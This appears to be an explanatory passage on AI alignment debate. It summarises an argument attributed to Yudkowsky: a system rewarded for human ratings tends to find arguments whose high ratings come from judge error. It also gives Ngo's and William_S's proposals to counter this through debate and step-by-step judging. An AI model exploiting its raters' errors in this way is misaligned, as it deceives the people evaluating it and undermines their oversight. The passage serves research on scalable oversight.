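Suppose an argument's rating is the sum of its merit and an error, which are independent and normally distributed around zero with variances of 1 and 10. An argument rated 11 then has an expected merit of 1 and an expected error of 10. If some kinds of argument produce especially large errors, searching harder for highly rated arguments will tend to find those kinds.

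Yudkowsky was describing a single system rewarded for people's ratings, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to expose the judge's error. Ngo agreed with the argument and saw it as a reason to try debate, which might let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments than they can now. Ngo expected this to fail eventually, but hoped debate would first help researchers find a better way to align AI.

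Another commenter, William_S, suggested having people judge one small step at a time, as in a mathematical proof, without seeing the earlier steps. Longer proofs don't need harder steps, so the judge's task would stay manageable as questions became more complex. William_S thought debate could work on arbitrary questions if researchers found a way to divide other arguments into such steps, but didn't know whether that was possible.
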